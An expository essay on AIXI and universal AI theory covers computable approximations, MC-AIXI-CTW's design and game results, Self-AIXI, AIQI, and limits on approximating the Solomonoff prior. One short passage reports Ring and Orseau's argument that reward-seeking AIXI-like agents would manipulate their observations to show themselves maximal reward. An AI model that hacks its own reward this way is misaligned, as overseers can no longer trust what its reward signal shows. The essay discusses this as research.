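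A finite table can also come close to an agent that plans forever, if we judge them by the reward they expect at the start. With a discount of 1% per cycle, rewards after cycle 459 contribute less than 1% of the greatest possible total. A table that copies AIXI for 459 cycles and then behaves in any way at all therefore has an expected reward that differs from AIXI's by less than 1% of that total. This is weaker than the ε-optimality that Leike and Hutter studied, which requires an agent to stay within the margin after every history, however long.

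Such a table is computable but impractical. Even with two actions and two percepts per cycle, it would need about 10^276 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

For any margin, some finite table comes within that margin of AIXI's expected reward, so in this sense AIXI does not set too high a limit to serve as an ideal. An upper limit is more informative if something achievable in principle comes close to it. If AIXI's only merit were that nothing can outperform it, an infallible oracle that answered every question would be an even better ideal, and equally impossible to build.

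### Termination provers and the fifth busy beaver

Software engineers have long worked around the halting problem. A tool cannot decide for every program whether it halts, but it can decide many cases correctly and return "unknown" for the rest. A common method is to look for a quantity that falls by at least one each time a loop repeats and never drops below zero. If a loop subtracts 1 from a positive whole number and stops at zero, that number is such a quantity, so the loop must end.

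In 2006, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a tool for proving that programs terminate, which could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines. They tried it on parts of Windows device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. A driver routine that never finishes can make a computer stop responding, so such a tool is valuable even if it works only on some programs.

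SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools that includes a termination category, rewards this kind of partial success. A tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program has the required property, one for correctly reporting that it doesn't, and none for answering "unknown". It loses 16 points for wrongly reporting a fault and 32 for wrongly declaring a program correct. A tool can therefore do well while leaving many questions open, provided it is almost never wrong.

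The busy beaver function shows that people can sometimes find particular values of an uncomputable function. Its value for *n* is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No program computes this function for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For example, we could find out whether a five-state machine halts by running it for the fifth busy beaver number of steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt.

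The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for that many steps, so the collaboration had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. There are about 17 trillion ways to fill in the rule table of a five-state machine. The proof leaves out redundant machines and determines whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 halts. The proof checker Coq has confirmed the argument.

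Such successes have limits. Logicians have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that this machine runs forever, so nobody can use them to prove what the busy beaver value for 750 states is. That value is still a definite whole number, and some program prints it, but nobody can prove from those axioms which one.

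Termination provers work because programmers usually write loops that end for reasons a tool can find. Only experience with practical agents can show whether the situations they face have a similarly helpful structure.

### What an approximation gives up

The Solomonoff prior and ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value function can be approximated even though they are uncomputable. On some universal machines, however, the exact choices of the original infinite-horizon AIXI cannot even be approximated.

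Computable approximations lose the property that made Solomonoff induction attractive, which is the ability to learn every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam identified this limitation in 1963. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, a program can generate a sequence by repeatedly calculating which bit the predictor rates as likelier to come next and outputting the other one. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, whereas Solomonoff induction would eventually learn the sequence.

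Philosophers have argued that two defences of the Solomonoff prior conflict. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that the forecasts from different machines almost certainly come to agree as data accumulates. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. But two computable approximations may fail on different sequences, and nothing guarantees that their forecasts will ever agree. Someone who relies on approximations therefore cannot count on long-run agreement to make the choice of machine harmless.

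The dilemma undermines a claim to universality more than any practical use. Putnam's sequence, like the environment μ, works against one particular predictor because its generating rule contains that predictor. A forecaster of rainfall or stock prices has little reason to expect such data.

Critics are also right that calling a system "an approximation of AIXI" explains nothing by itself. The phrase becomes informative when someone specifies which parts of the definition the system replaces and measures what is lost by replacing them. The replacements were specified for MC-AIXI-CTW, a working program derived from AIXI, so the description is meaningful for that program.

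In most systems, the replacements are the hard part. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. Progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how promising a position is. AIXI's definition includes no such shortcuts because it assumes unlimited computation. Wang and Goertzel are therefore right that it omits much of what makes a practical system intelligent.

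### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Uncomputability also causes a problem within the theory. Because no program can generate AIXI's choices, AIXI has no correct hypothesis about a second AIXI or about a world in which some part produces AIXI's own decisions. Its hypothesis class includes environments that are only lower semicomputable, but this doesn't help, because a program that could confirm each action AIXI takes could also compute those actions. AIXI treats its actions as inputs that reach the environment from outside.

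This matters because, as Leike and Hutter note, Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. They call this a weak assumption because AIXI's class of hypotheses is so large. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that sits outside its environment, like a player at a game console. But a robot's computer is part of the world the robot is trying to predict. According to Genewein and colleagues, it is widely but not universally accepted that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. If so, AIXI could not exist in any of the physical worlds it is supposed to learn about.

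In the well-known anvil problem, critics argue that a direct approximation of AIXI would drop an anvil on the computer running it, because it assigns no probability to its thinking taking place there. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth accepts that AIXI wrongly treats itself as separate from its environment, but expects that a small modification could at least patch the problem. He adds that standard training methods for language models do not address it either. The essay originally promised rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth now calls that a drastic overstatement and considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but too informal.

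In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state the commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence to predict. A theory precise enough for researchers to prove where it fails has some value, even as a description of what not to build.

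Making the agent computable does not by itself remove the defect. AIXItl considers only programs within fixed limits on length and running time, but running AIXItl takes far longer than its own time limit, so it is outside its own class too. A remedy has to enlarge the class until it contains the agent, as constructions based on reflective oracles do. Genewein and colleagues credit one of these, the framework by Meulemans and colleagues, with addressing AIXI's inability to consider either itself or other agents like it.

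### Whether the ideal has guided research

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter answers the charge of uselessness by arguing that a formal theory, "even if not computable, is often a great step toward solving a problem", and that AI should be no exception. This is partly a claim about the history of science, so it needs examples.

Hutter's own example is the Minimum Description Length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models, which he presents as a scaled-down form of universal induction. It selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data with the model's help. For instance, a complicated formula can produce a curve that passes through all of twenty measurements, but the formula takes many bits to write down. Statisticians can use the method because they replace Kolmogorov complexity with a code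 whose lengths they can calculate. The example supports the claim that an uncomputable ideal can lead to a usable method, although it concerns prediction and not AIXI's choice of actions.

Studying ideal agents can also reveal problems before anyone can build such agents. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving several AIXI-like agents a device that could alter everything they observe. Without needing a working program, they argued that an agent seeking reward would use the device to show itself the highest possible reward, whereas an agent seeking knowledge would not. Engineers still have to check whether a particular trained system behaves the same way.

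Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine is also impossible to build, but engineers often use it to calculate, from just two temperatures, the highest efficiency any engine can reach. Between 800 and 300 kelvin, for example, that limit is 62.5%. Engineers can't get a comparable figure from AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest possible score, but the measure is also uncomputable, so engineers cannot use it to calculate how far a real system falls short.

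Evidence also suggests that AIXI has had little influence on practice. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that Universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and they expect that builders may reach superintelligence before theorists unify the foundations. Wyeth, a self-described AIXI enthusiast, says academic publications on AIXI are sparse, and found nothing in a broad 2024 review of technical AI safety that seemed to advance AIXI theory or even use its tools. This makes it hard to argue that AIXI diverts much effort from practical work, but it also weakens the case that the theory has been an important guide.

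Goertzel describes how the relationship between theory and practice has varied across AI. Genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on evolution, began with an analogy to biology and produced solid experiments long before a useful theory existed. Neural networks had fairly useful theory early on but only toy-scale results for decades, until the supporting technology matured. A shortage of practical results is therefore weak evidence that a theory will never be useful. Goertzel also writes that nobody yet has a theory that can guide AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. He nevertheless regards Hutter and his students as the best example of researchers who derive practical systems from a general theory, and credits them with several "relatively practical" prototypes.

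## MC-AIXI-CTW, a working program derived from AIXI

The best known of these prototypes is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that learns simple games by trial and error on an ordinary workstation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) describes how it works. The program keeps the outline of AIXI's formula but replaces the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run. Context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method, replaces the mixture over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently succeeded in computer Go, replaces exhaustive planning.

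### A mixture over suffix trees

The program records everything that happens as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which are sets of rules for how far back to look and what probability to give the next bit. One tree in the paper has three rules. The first applies if the last bit was 1, the second if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and the third if the last two were both 0. Each rule has its own probability, and under the second, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.3.

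The program learns these probabilities by counting. If a rule has applied *a* times before a 0 and *b* times before a 1, the program estimates the probability of a 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). For example, after one 0 and three 1s, the estimate is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

Like AIXI, the program gives simple hypotheses more weight, but it measures simplicity by the size of the tree, not by Kolmogorov complexity. A tree *M* has a code length Γ(*M*) of one bit for each node, not counting nodes at the maximum depth *D*, and its prior weight is 2^(−Γ(*M*)). The tree with three rules has five nodes, so with a maximum depth of 3 its weight is 1/32. The weights of all the trees add up to exactly one.

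There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5, and for a depth of 32 the number of trees has about 760 million digits. CTW adds up the predictions of all of them without listing them. For each context *n*, meaning a particular run of recent bits, it calculates

$$P_n=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

KT*ₙ* is the probability that the counting rule alone gives to the bits seen after context *n*. *P*ₙ₀ and *P*ₙ₁ are the formula's values for the two contexts that look one bit further back. The formula gives half the weight to trees that stop at *n* and half to trees that go deeper, and at the maximum depth only the counting rule remains. Expanding the formula from the shortest context produces the full weighted sum over trees. Each new bit affects only one path of contexts, so the number of steps in an update is proportional to *D*. At depth 32, an update changes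 33 nodes.

To turn this predictor into a model of an environment, Veness and colleagues add the agent's actions to the context without predicting them. They also keep a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept. The mixture becomes

$$\Upsilon(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(e_{1:t}\mid M,\,a_{1:t})$$

where *M* now stands for one tree per percept bit and Γ(*M*) for their total code length. This has the same form as AIXI's mixture ξ, with trees in place of programs. The program computes it exactly, and the time needed to process a percept does not grow with experience. In the Pac-Man experiment, with 24-bit percepts and a depth of at least 96, each percept changes about 2,600 nodes.

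### Sampling possible futures

Even with this simpler model, exhaustive planning would be infeasible. Pac-Man has four actions and 24-bit percepts, so planning just four cycles ahead would mean considering about 2 × 10^31 possible futures.

The program samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures by simulation. Each simulation starts from the current history. The program chooses an action, draws a percept at random from its model, and repeats this up to a horizon of *m* cycles. It stores the histories it visits in a search tree, along with the average reward that followed each one. When a simulation reaches a history not yet in the tree, the program adds that history and chooses the remaining actions at random. During each simulation, the program updates its model as if the simulated percepts had occurred, and afterwards it reverses the updates.

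Inside the search tree, the program tries each action once and then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward found so far after taking *a* at history *h*, scaled by the range of possible rewards. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, where *T* counts visits and *C* sets how strongly it favours them. Suppose *C* is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through *h*. Ninety took action α, with a scaled average of 0.6, and ten took β, with 0.4. Then α scores 0.83 and β scores 1.08, so the next simulation tries β in case its low average was due to chance. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the values exhaustive planning would give for the program's own model.

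AIXI gathers information whenever it calculates that knowing more will increase its later reward. A program that plans four cycles ahead misses most such benefits, so Veness and colleagues make it take random actions at a gradually falling rate. In Pac-Man, it at first acts almost entirely at random, and after 100,000 cycles it still chooses about 37% of its actions that way. Veness and colleagues describe the need for this rule of thumb as one of the program's two main limitations.

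### Eight small problems and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems without telling it the rules of any of them. After the program had learned for a period, they switched off its random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows the resources the program used to come close to the best possible score on the eight smaller problems. The last column shows the results when they replaced the tree search with a simpler method, which compares only the immediate actions and plays randomly after that. The reward scales differ between problems.

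| Problem | Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find the right cell of four, without useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese, sensing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
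| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing one's position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

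Some of these problems require planning ahead. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise moves at random. The best strategy is to play scissors, lose to rock a third of the time, and then beat the repeated rock with paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, which matches the program's score. In the tiger problem, listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 and meeting the tiger loses 100, so opening a door after one report loses 6.5 on average, while opening it after two matching reports gains about 6.7.

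The full tree search made a clear difference only in rock-paper-scissors and the extended tiger problem. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their "modest set of test domains", where learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

Veness and colleagues compared the program with two other general learners. U-Tree distinguishes between histories when a statistical test suggests that they lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a scheme borrowed from file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem where they could be compared, but the comparison has weaknesses. No public reference version of U-Tree existed, so they had to write and tune their own, which was too slow for long runs. Active-LZ could not run on tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle.

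Pac-Man was the largest test, with about 10^60 possible states. The program sensed adjacent walls, the smell of nearby food, and any food or ghosts in a direct line of sight, but not the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Each cycle takes up 26 bits of history, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles.

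These results are modest compared with those of later reinforcement learning programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and thought this feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW. In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from images of the screen and scored at least 75% as well as a professional games tester on more than half of them. Veness and Silver were among its creators, but DQN used a neural network to estimate the value of each action and had no context trees or model of the environment. It took 28,224 pixel values as input at each step. Veness and colleagues had already called it unrealistic to expect MC-AIXI-CTW to cope with real-world images or sound.

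### Hutter's answer to the critics

Hutter's survey describes the program as "finally muting earlier critique that UAI [universal artificial intelligence] is only a theory". This is a fair answer to critics who claim that nothing usable can come from an uncomputable definition, since one working program refutes that claim. The program also keeps two parts of AIXI's design, a mixture of environments weighted by simplicity and a planner that maximizes expected reward under that mixture.

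AIXI's share of the credit is harder to judge. CTW dates from 1995 and the search method from 2006, and neither was developed for AIXI. In the late 1990s, before Hutter proposed AIXI, Nobuo Suematsu and Akira Hayashi built learners that combined suffix trees with planning. Their algorithm used only the most probable tree and gave all trees equal prior weight, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all trees and favours small ones. AIXI provided a reason for these choices and a way to fit the parts together, but researchers might have arrived at a similar program without it.

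The survey also says that AIXI itself "is able to learn from scratch" to play these games, but the player was MC-AIXI-CTW, which does not converge to AIXI. Its choices approach those of an exhaustive planner with the same trees and horizon as the number of simulations grows, and it learns from experience which trees predict best. More simulations and experience don't add hypotheses that were missing at the start, and the trees leave out nearly all of the programs in AIXI's mixture.

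For example, suppose a light flashes in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A very short program generates this pattern, so Solomonoff induction would learn it after a limited number of mistakes. A suffix tree cannot learn it, because once the gaps are longer than the tree's context, that context contains only darkness before each flash and before nearly every cycle without one. A deeper tree would not help, because each gap is longer than any before it, and a method that counts what followed the same context in the past has no earlier case to count.

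The paper's title therefore uses "approximation" more loosely than logicians or engineers usually do. The program's answers do not converge to AIXI's, and nobody has measured how far apart they are. Veness and colleagues instead approximate the formula, replacing its unmanageable parts with manageable ones. The successful experiments show that the replacements work on these problems, but they are not evidence that AIXI can be approximated.

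### If AIXI had a different level

MC-AIXI-CTW would not change if AIXI were one level higher or lower in the arithmetical hierarchy. The program needs a tree depth, a horizon, a number of simulations and an exploration rate, and none of these depends on AIXI's level. It never uses Kolmogorov complexity or a universal machine. The possibility of exact ties between actions raises the upper bound on AIXI's level by one, but the program just compares two estimates after a fixed number of simulations.

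Whether exact AIXI with a finite lifetime is limit computable is an open question, and neither answer would change MC-AIXI-CTW's performance. The program would still need 2.5 seconds per action to earn 0.25 per round at rock-paper-scissors. Even if AIXI were computable, engineers would probably still have to replace its planning with something faster, as they do in chess.

In the 2012 survey, Hutter described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as limit computable. Three years later, he and Leike could prove only the weaker upper bound Δ3 for that agent. This change in the theory did not affect MC-AIXI-CTW or its scores.

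The program's performance depends on whether its trees can describe the environment. Veness and colleagues prove that if they can, the average squared error in the model's estimates of the value of any fixed policy is at most of the order of log *b*/*b* after *b* cycles. The constant depends on the horizon, the rewards and the size of the trees. The bound applies to values computed exactly from the model, not to estimates from a limited number of simulations.

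### Self-AIXI and later agents

Several researchers have since extended the program or developed other agents from the same theory. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng let the trees use logical features of the history instead of only the most recent bits, and tested the agent on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks. Veness and colleagues had suggested this kind of extension. It enlarges the set of hypotheses, which more computing time alone cannot do.

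Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), propose an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces most of the planning with learning. AIXI discards the work it has put into a plan and starts again after every observation. Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies as well as a mixture of environments, and it uses the policies to predict its own future behaviour. At each step it chooses

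$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here ω and *w* are the current weights of the policies and environments, and *Q* is the expected reward from taking action *a* and then following policy π in environment ν. The agent looks for the best action only at the current step. That choice becomes part of the data from which it predicts its future behaviour, so each small improvement carries over into later predictions. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that this arguably describes human planning too, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will follow.

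Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions, but they only conjecture that one of these assumptions holds in ordinary cases. Exact Self-AIXI is also uncomputable when its hypotheses include every computable environment. In their experiments, a version built with CTW and Monte Carlo tree search did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

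Their paper also classifies MC-AIXI-CTW as both practical and Bayes-optimal, and DQN and DeepMind's later MuZero as practical but not Bayes-optimal. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected reward given its own prior beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are good. MuZero played chess, Go and dozens of Atari games at a very high level without being Bayes-optimal.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) builds on Self-AIXI but reports no experiments. Kim and Lee (2026) report some in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. For each available action, it predicts the total reward over the next few cycles, rounded to one of a small number of levels, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour if its hypotheses include the true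 pattern of rewards under its own policy. They also prove, without the conjectured assumption, a convergence result for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes explores at random.

They built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same running time on all three. It decides much faster because it runs no simulations, and it completed 100,000 cycles while MC-AIXI-CTW was limited to 10,000.

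MC-AIXI-CTW had far fewer resources here than in the original experiments. It ran 200 simulations per action at rock-paper-scissors, compared with the 5,000 that Veness and colleagues used for near-optimal play, and 40 instead of 500 on the grid. At Kuhn poker it had 10,000 cycles of experience instead of five million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, so their result shows that AIQI-CTW needs less computation on these problems, not that it can ultimately play better. All three problems come from the 2011 paper, and the new experiments do not show whether either program could handle larger ones.

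Future versions might use a trained network in place of the context trees. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows why accurate predictions in training would not guarantee good decisions. A planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it may favor situations where its model overestimates reward and had little training data. In the worst cases, a small average error in training can grow by a factor proportional to 2^*K*, where *K* is the complexity of the environment, and grow further if the planner often visits situations that were rare in training. For an environment with a 20-bit description, 2^*K* is about a million. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids this problem because it calculates its mixture exactly. Making a predictor computable is not enough to prevent the problem, because Suwandi proves that the error can grow by the full amount even with computable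 predictors.

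## Computing the Solomonoff prior from below

MC-AIXI-CTW can calculate its mixture exactly because the mixture contains only suffix trees. The Solomonoff prior *M* includes every program, so no program can calculate it exactly, but a program can produce estimates that approach it from below. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often cite this when critics object that the prior is uncomputable. Whether it answers the objection depends on what a forecaster can conclude from an estimate when making a prediction.

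### Adding up programs as they finish

The procedure for estimating *M*(*x*) works in rounds. In round *t*, it runs every program of up to *t* bits for *t* steps. Each time it finds a new minimal program of ℓ bits that prints *x*, it adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. Running each program to completion before starting the next would leave the procedure stuck at the first infinite loop.

The total never falls, because the machine cannot erase its output. It approaches *M*(*x*) because every program that prints *x* runs long enough to do so in some round. Leike and Hutter give essentially this argument for the lower semicomputability of *M*.

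The amount of computation per round grows quickly. Round 20 runs about two million programs, and round 100 runs about 2.5 × 10^30. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about eight million years for round 100 alone. The number of rounds needed is a separate problem.

A one-sided estimate still has uses. Anyone who finds a 50-bit program for *x* has proved that *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−50) and that the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is at most 50. Similarly, compressing a file to a small size proves that it has a short description, but failing to compress it doesn't rule out a short description that nobody has found. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) notes that even though no program can bound the convergence of such an approximation, a program can use it to list all the strings whose complexity is at most a given number, and that some hard proofs depend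 on such lists.

We can also calculate an upper bound on *M*(*x*). Once a program prints something that conflicts with *x*, its weight can never count towards *M*(*x*), so we can subtract all such weights from 1. But the upper and lower bounds don't converge to the same value, because some programs run forever without printing enough to match *x* or conflict with it. If those programs had no weight, the bounds would converge to the same value and *M* would be computable.

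### A forecast that changes after a billion steps

A forecaster needs the probability that the next symbol is 1, which is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). Suppose that three programs fit the data so far and that each prints the data and its prediction at the same step. The program 10 has weight 1/4, predicts 1 and finishes at step 5. The program 110 has weight 1/8, predicts 0 and finishes at step 20. The program 0 has weight 1/2 and also predicts 0, but it finishes at step one billion.

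| Steps | Program that finishes | Weight for 1 | Weight for 0 | Estimated probability of 1 | Range still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1 |
| 20 | 110 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/4 to 7/8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 2/7 | 1/4 to 3/8 |

After step 20, the estimate stays at 2/3 for almost a billion steps. Then the shortest program finishes, and because it has more weight than the other two combined, the estimate drops to 2/7. This drop can't be predicted from the earlier output. A forecaster who took the long stable period as a sign of convergence would bet on 1, although the exact forecast gives 0 a probability of 5/7.

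The estimate can also rise again. The three programs account for 7/8 of all possible coin-flip sequences, and the remaining 1/8 consists of inputs that begin with 111. If the program 111 finished at step two billion and predicted 1, the estimate would rise to 3/8. The estimates of *M*(*x*1) and *M*(*x*) never fall, but their ratio rises when a late program predicts 1 and falls when it predicts 0.

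The last column shows the range we get if all the undecided weight goes to 0 or all of it goes to 1. For a real universal machine and a long record of data, this range is usually too wide to help. If some 20-bit program loops forever without printing anything, at least 2^(−20) of the total weight, about a millionth, stays undecided. The programs that fit a hundred irregular bits may have a combined weight of only about 2^(−100), so the range would cover almost everything from 0 to 1. We could narrow it by proving that particular programs will never print anything, but no method can do this for every program that never prints.

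The estimated forecast converges in the limit, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that a later estimate need not be more accurate than an earlier one. No procedure can approximate the forecast from below with steadily improving estimates. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

Suppose a program could approximate each of Solomonoff induction's forecasts from below, using estimates that never fall. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a 1 rose above one half. This would happen eventually, because Solomonoff induction learns an endless run of 1s. We would then write a 0 and repeat the process. A program could generate the whole sequence, so Solomonoff induction should learn it. But it would give each of infinitely many 0s a probability below one half,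 which is a contradiction. The argument needs estimates that never fall, because otherwise an estimate above one half would not establish that the true probability is above one half.

### Why no program can say when to stop

A computable convergence bound would remove the uncertainty in the toy example. It would also make the forecast computable, because we could calculate the number of rounds needed, run the approximation for that long and print the result. To rule out such a bound, we still have to show that the forecast is not computable.

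Suppose the prior's forecast of the next bit were computable. Putnam's construction then gives a program that calculates the probability of each possible next bit to within 0.05 and writes the one that looks less likely. The two true probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chosen bit has a true probability of at most 0.6. The prior therefore gives the first *t* bits of this sequence a probability of at most 0.6^*t*. If the program is 200 bits long, the prior must also give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−200). After 272 bits, 0.6^*t* is smaller than 2^(−200), so the two bounds contradict each other. The forecast is therefore uncomputable and has no computable convergence bound. Leike and Hutter's proof that *M* is uncomputable uses the same construction without the allowance for rounding.

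The first half of this argument applies to everything that is limit computable but not computable. That includes the limit computable reflective oracle and, on the universal machines Leike and Hutter constructed, ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value function. For all of these, a proof that an approximation converges is also a proof that it converges without a computable bound.

The estimates for a particular string still reach any given accuracy after finitely many rounds. Kolmogorov complexity is a clear example. Its values are whole numbers and its estimates only fall, so they must stop changing after finitely many drops, at a step "which we are not able to bound", in the words of *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008). For any finite list of strings, some number of rounds is enough for all of them, but no program takes any string and computes a sufficient number for it.

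Restricting attention to easy strings does not help much either. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that no program can give the exact complexity on any infinite subset of strings. If one could, a short program could search the subset for a string with a complexity of at least a million and print it. But if that search program took 1,000 bits, the string it printed would have a complexity of at most 1,000, which is a contradiction. By contrast, termination provers can correctly decide infinitely many cases of the halting problem.

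Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed set of axioms cannot prove every true statement of the form "this string has complexity above *n*" once *n* is somewhat larger than the complexity of the axioms.

### Waiting for the slowest program

The waiting time is directly connected to the busy beaver function. Every *n*-bit program whose first output is 0 contributes 2^(−*n*) to *M*(0), the prior's value for the one-symbol string 0. Once the estimate is less than 2^(−*n*) below *M*(0), all programs of *n* bits or fewer that print a 0 first must already have printed it, because adding the weight of another would push the estimate above *M*(0). The procedure must therefore have run for at least as long as the slowest of these programs takes to print its first 0.

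That slowest time is a version of the busy beaver function, with program length in place of the number of states. It eventually outgrows every computable function, since a computable upper bound on it would solve the halting problem. *Kolmogorov complexities Kmax, Kmin on computable partially ordered sets* (2008) includes the corresponding result that no computable function bounds the time at which the approximations of Kolmogorov complexity, or of the busy beaver function itself, stop changing.

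To guarantee one more binary digit of *M*(0), the procedure has to wait for programs one bit longer. Small Turing machines show how quickly the wait can grow. Every five-state machine that halts does so within about 47 million steps, but one known six-state machine halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

This limits what can be guaranteed, but many estimates may be accurate long before anyone can prove it. A program that finishes late changes a forecast noticeably only if it fits the data and is not much longer than the programs that have already finished. If the slow program in the toy example had been 40 bits longer, it would have moved the estimate of 2/3 by less than a trillionth. The estimate at step 20 would then have been very accurate, but a forecaster could not have known this at the time, because the output up to that point would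 have been the same as in the original example.

### Two clocks

Solomonoff induction also has a reputation for converging very fast, which rests on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose that a computable probability law μ generates the data. The theorem compares Solomonoff's forecast with the true probability at each step, squares the difference and adds up the squares:

$$\mathbf{E}_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

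Here *x*₍<t₎ stands for the symbols before step *t*, and **E** for the average over the data μ might generate. The total error over an infinite future is at most about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the law. For a law with a 100-bit description, the limit is about 35. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average at most about 3,500 forecasts are that far off.

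The proof starts from dominance, meaning that the prior *M*(*x*) is at least about 2^(−*K*(μ)) times μ(*x*) for every string *x*. The logarithm of μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*) is therefore at most about *K*(μ) ln 2. This logarithm is *M*'s total extra loss compared with μ over the symbols of *x*. The loss on each symbol is the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for it. On average, the extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts, so dividing the bound by two gives the theorem.

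*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a related bound on future errors, which depends on how much of μ's description the data has not yet revealed. Suppose each symbol is a million-bit picture and the same picture appears every time. The bound on total error is on the order of a million, but after the picture has appeared once, the bound on future error is a small constant.

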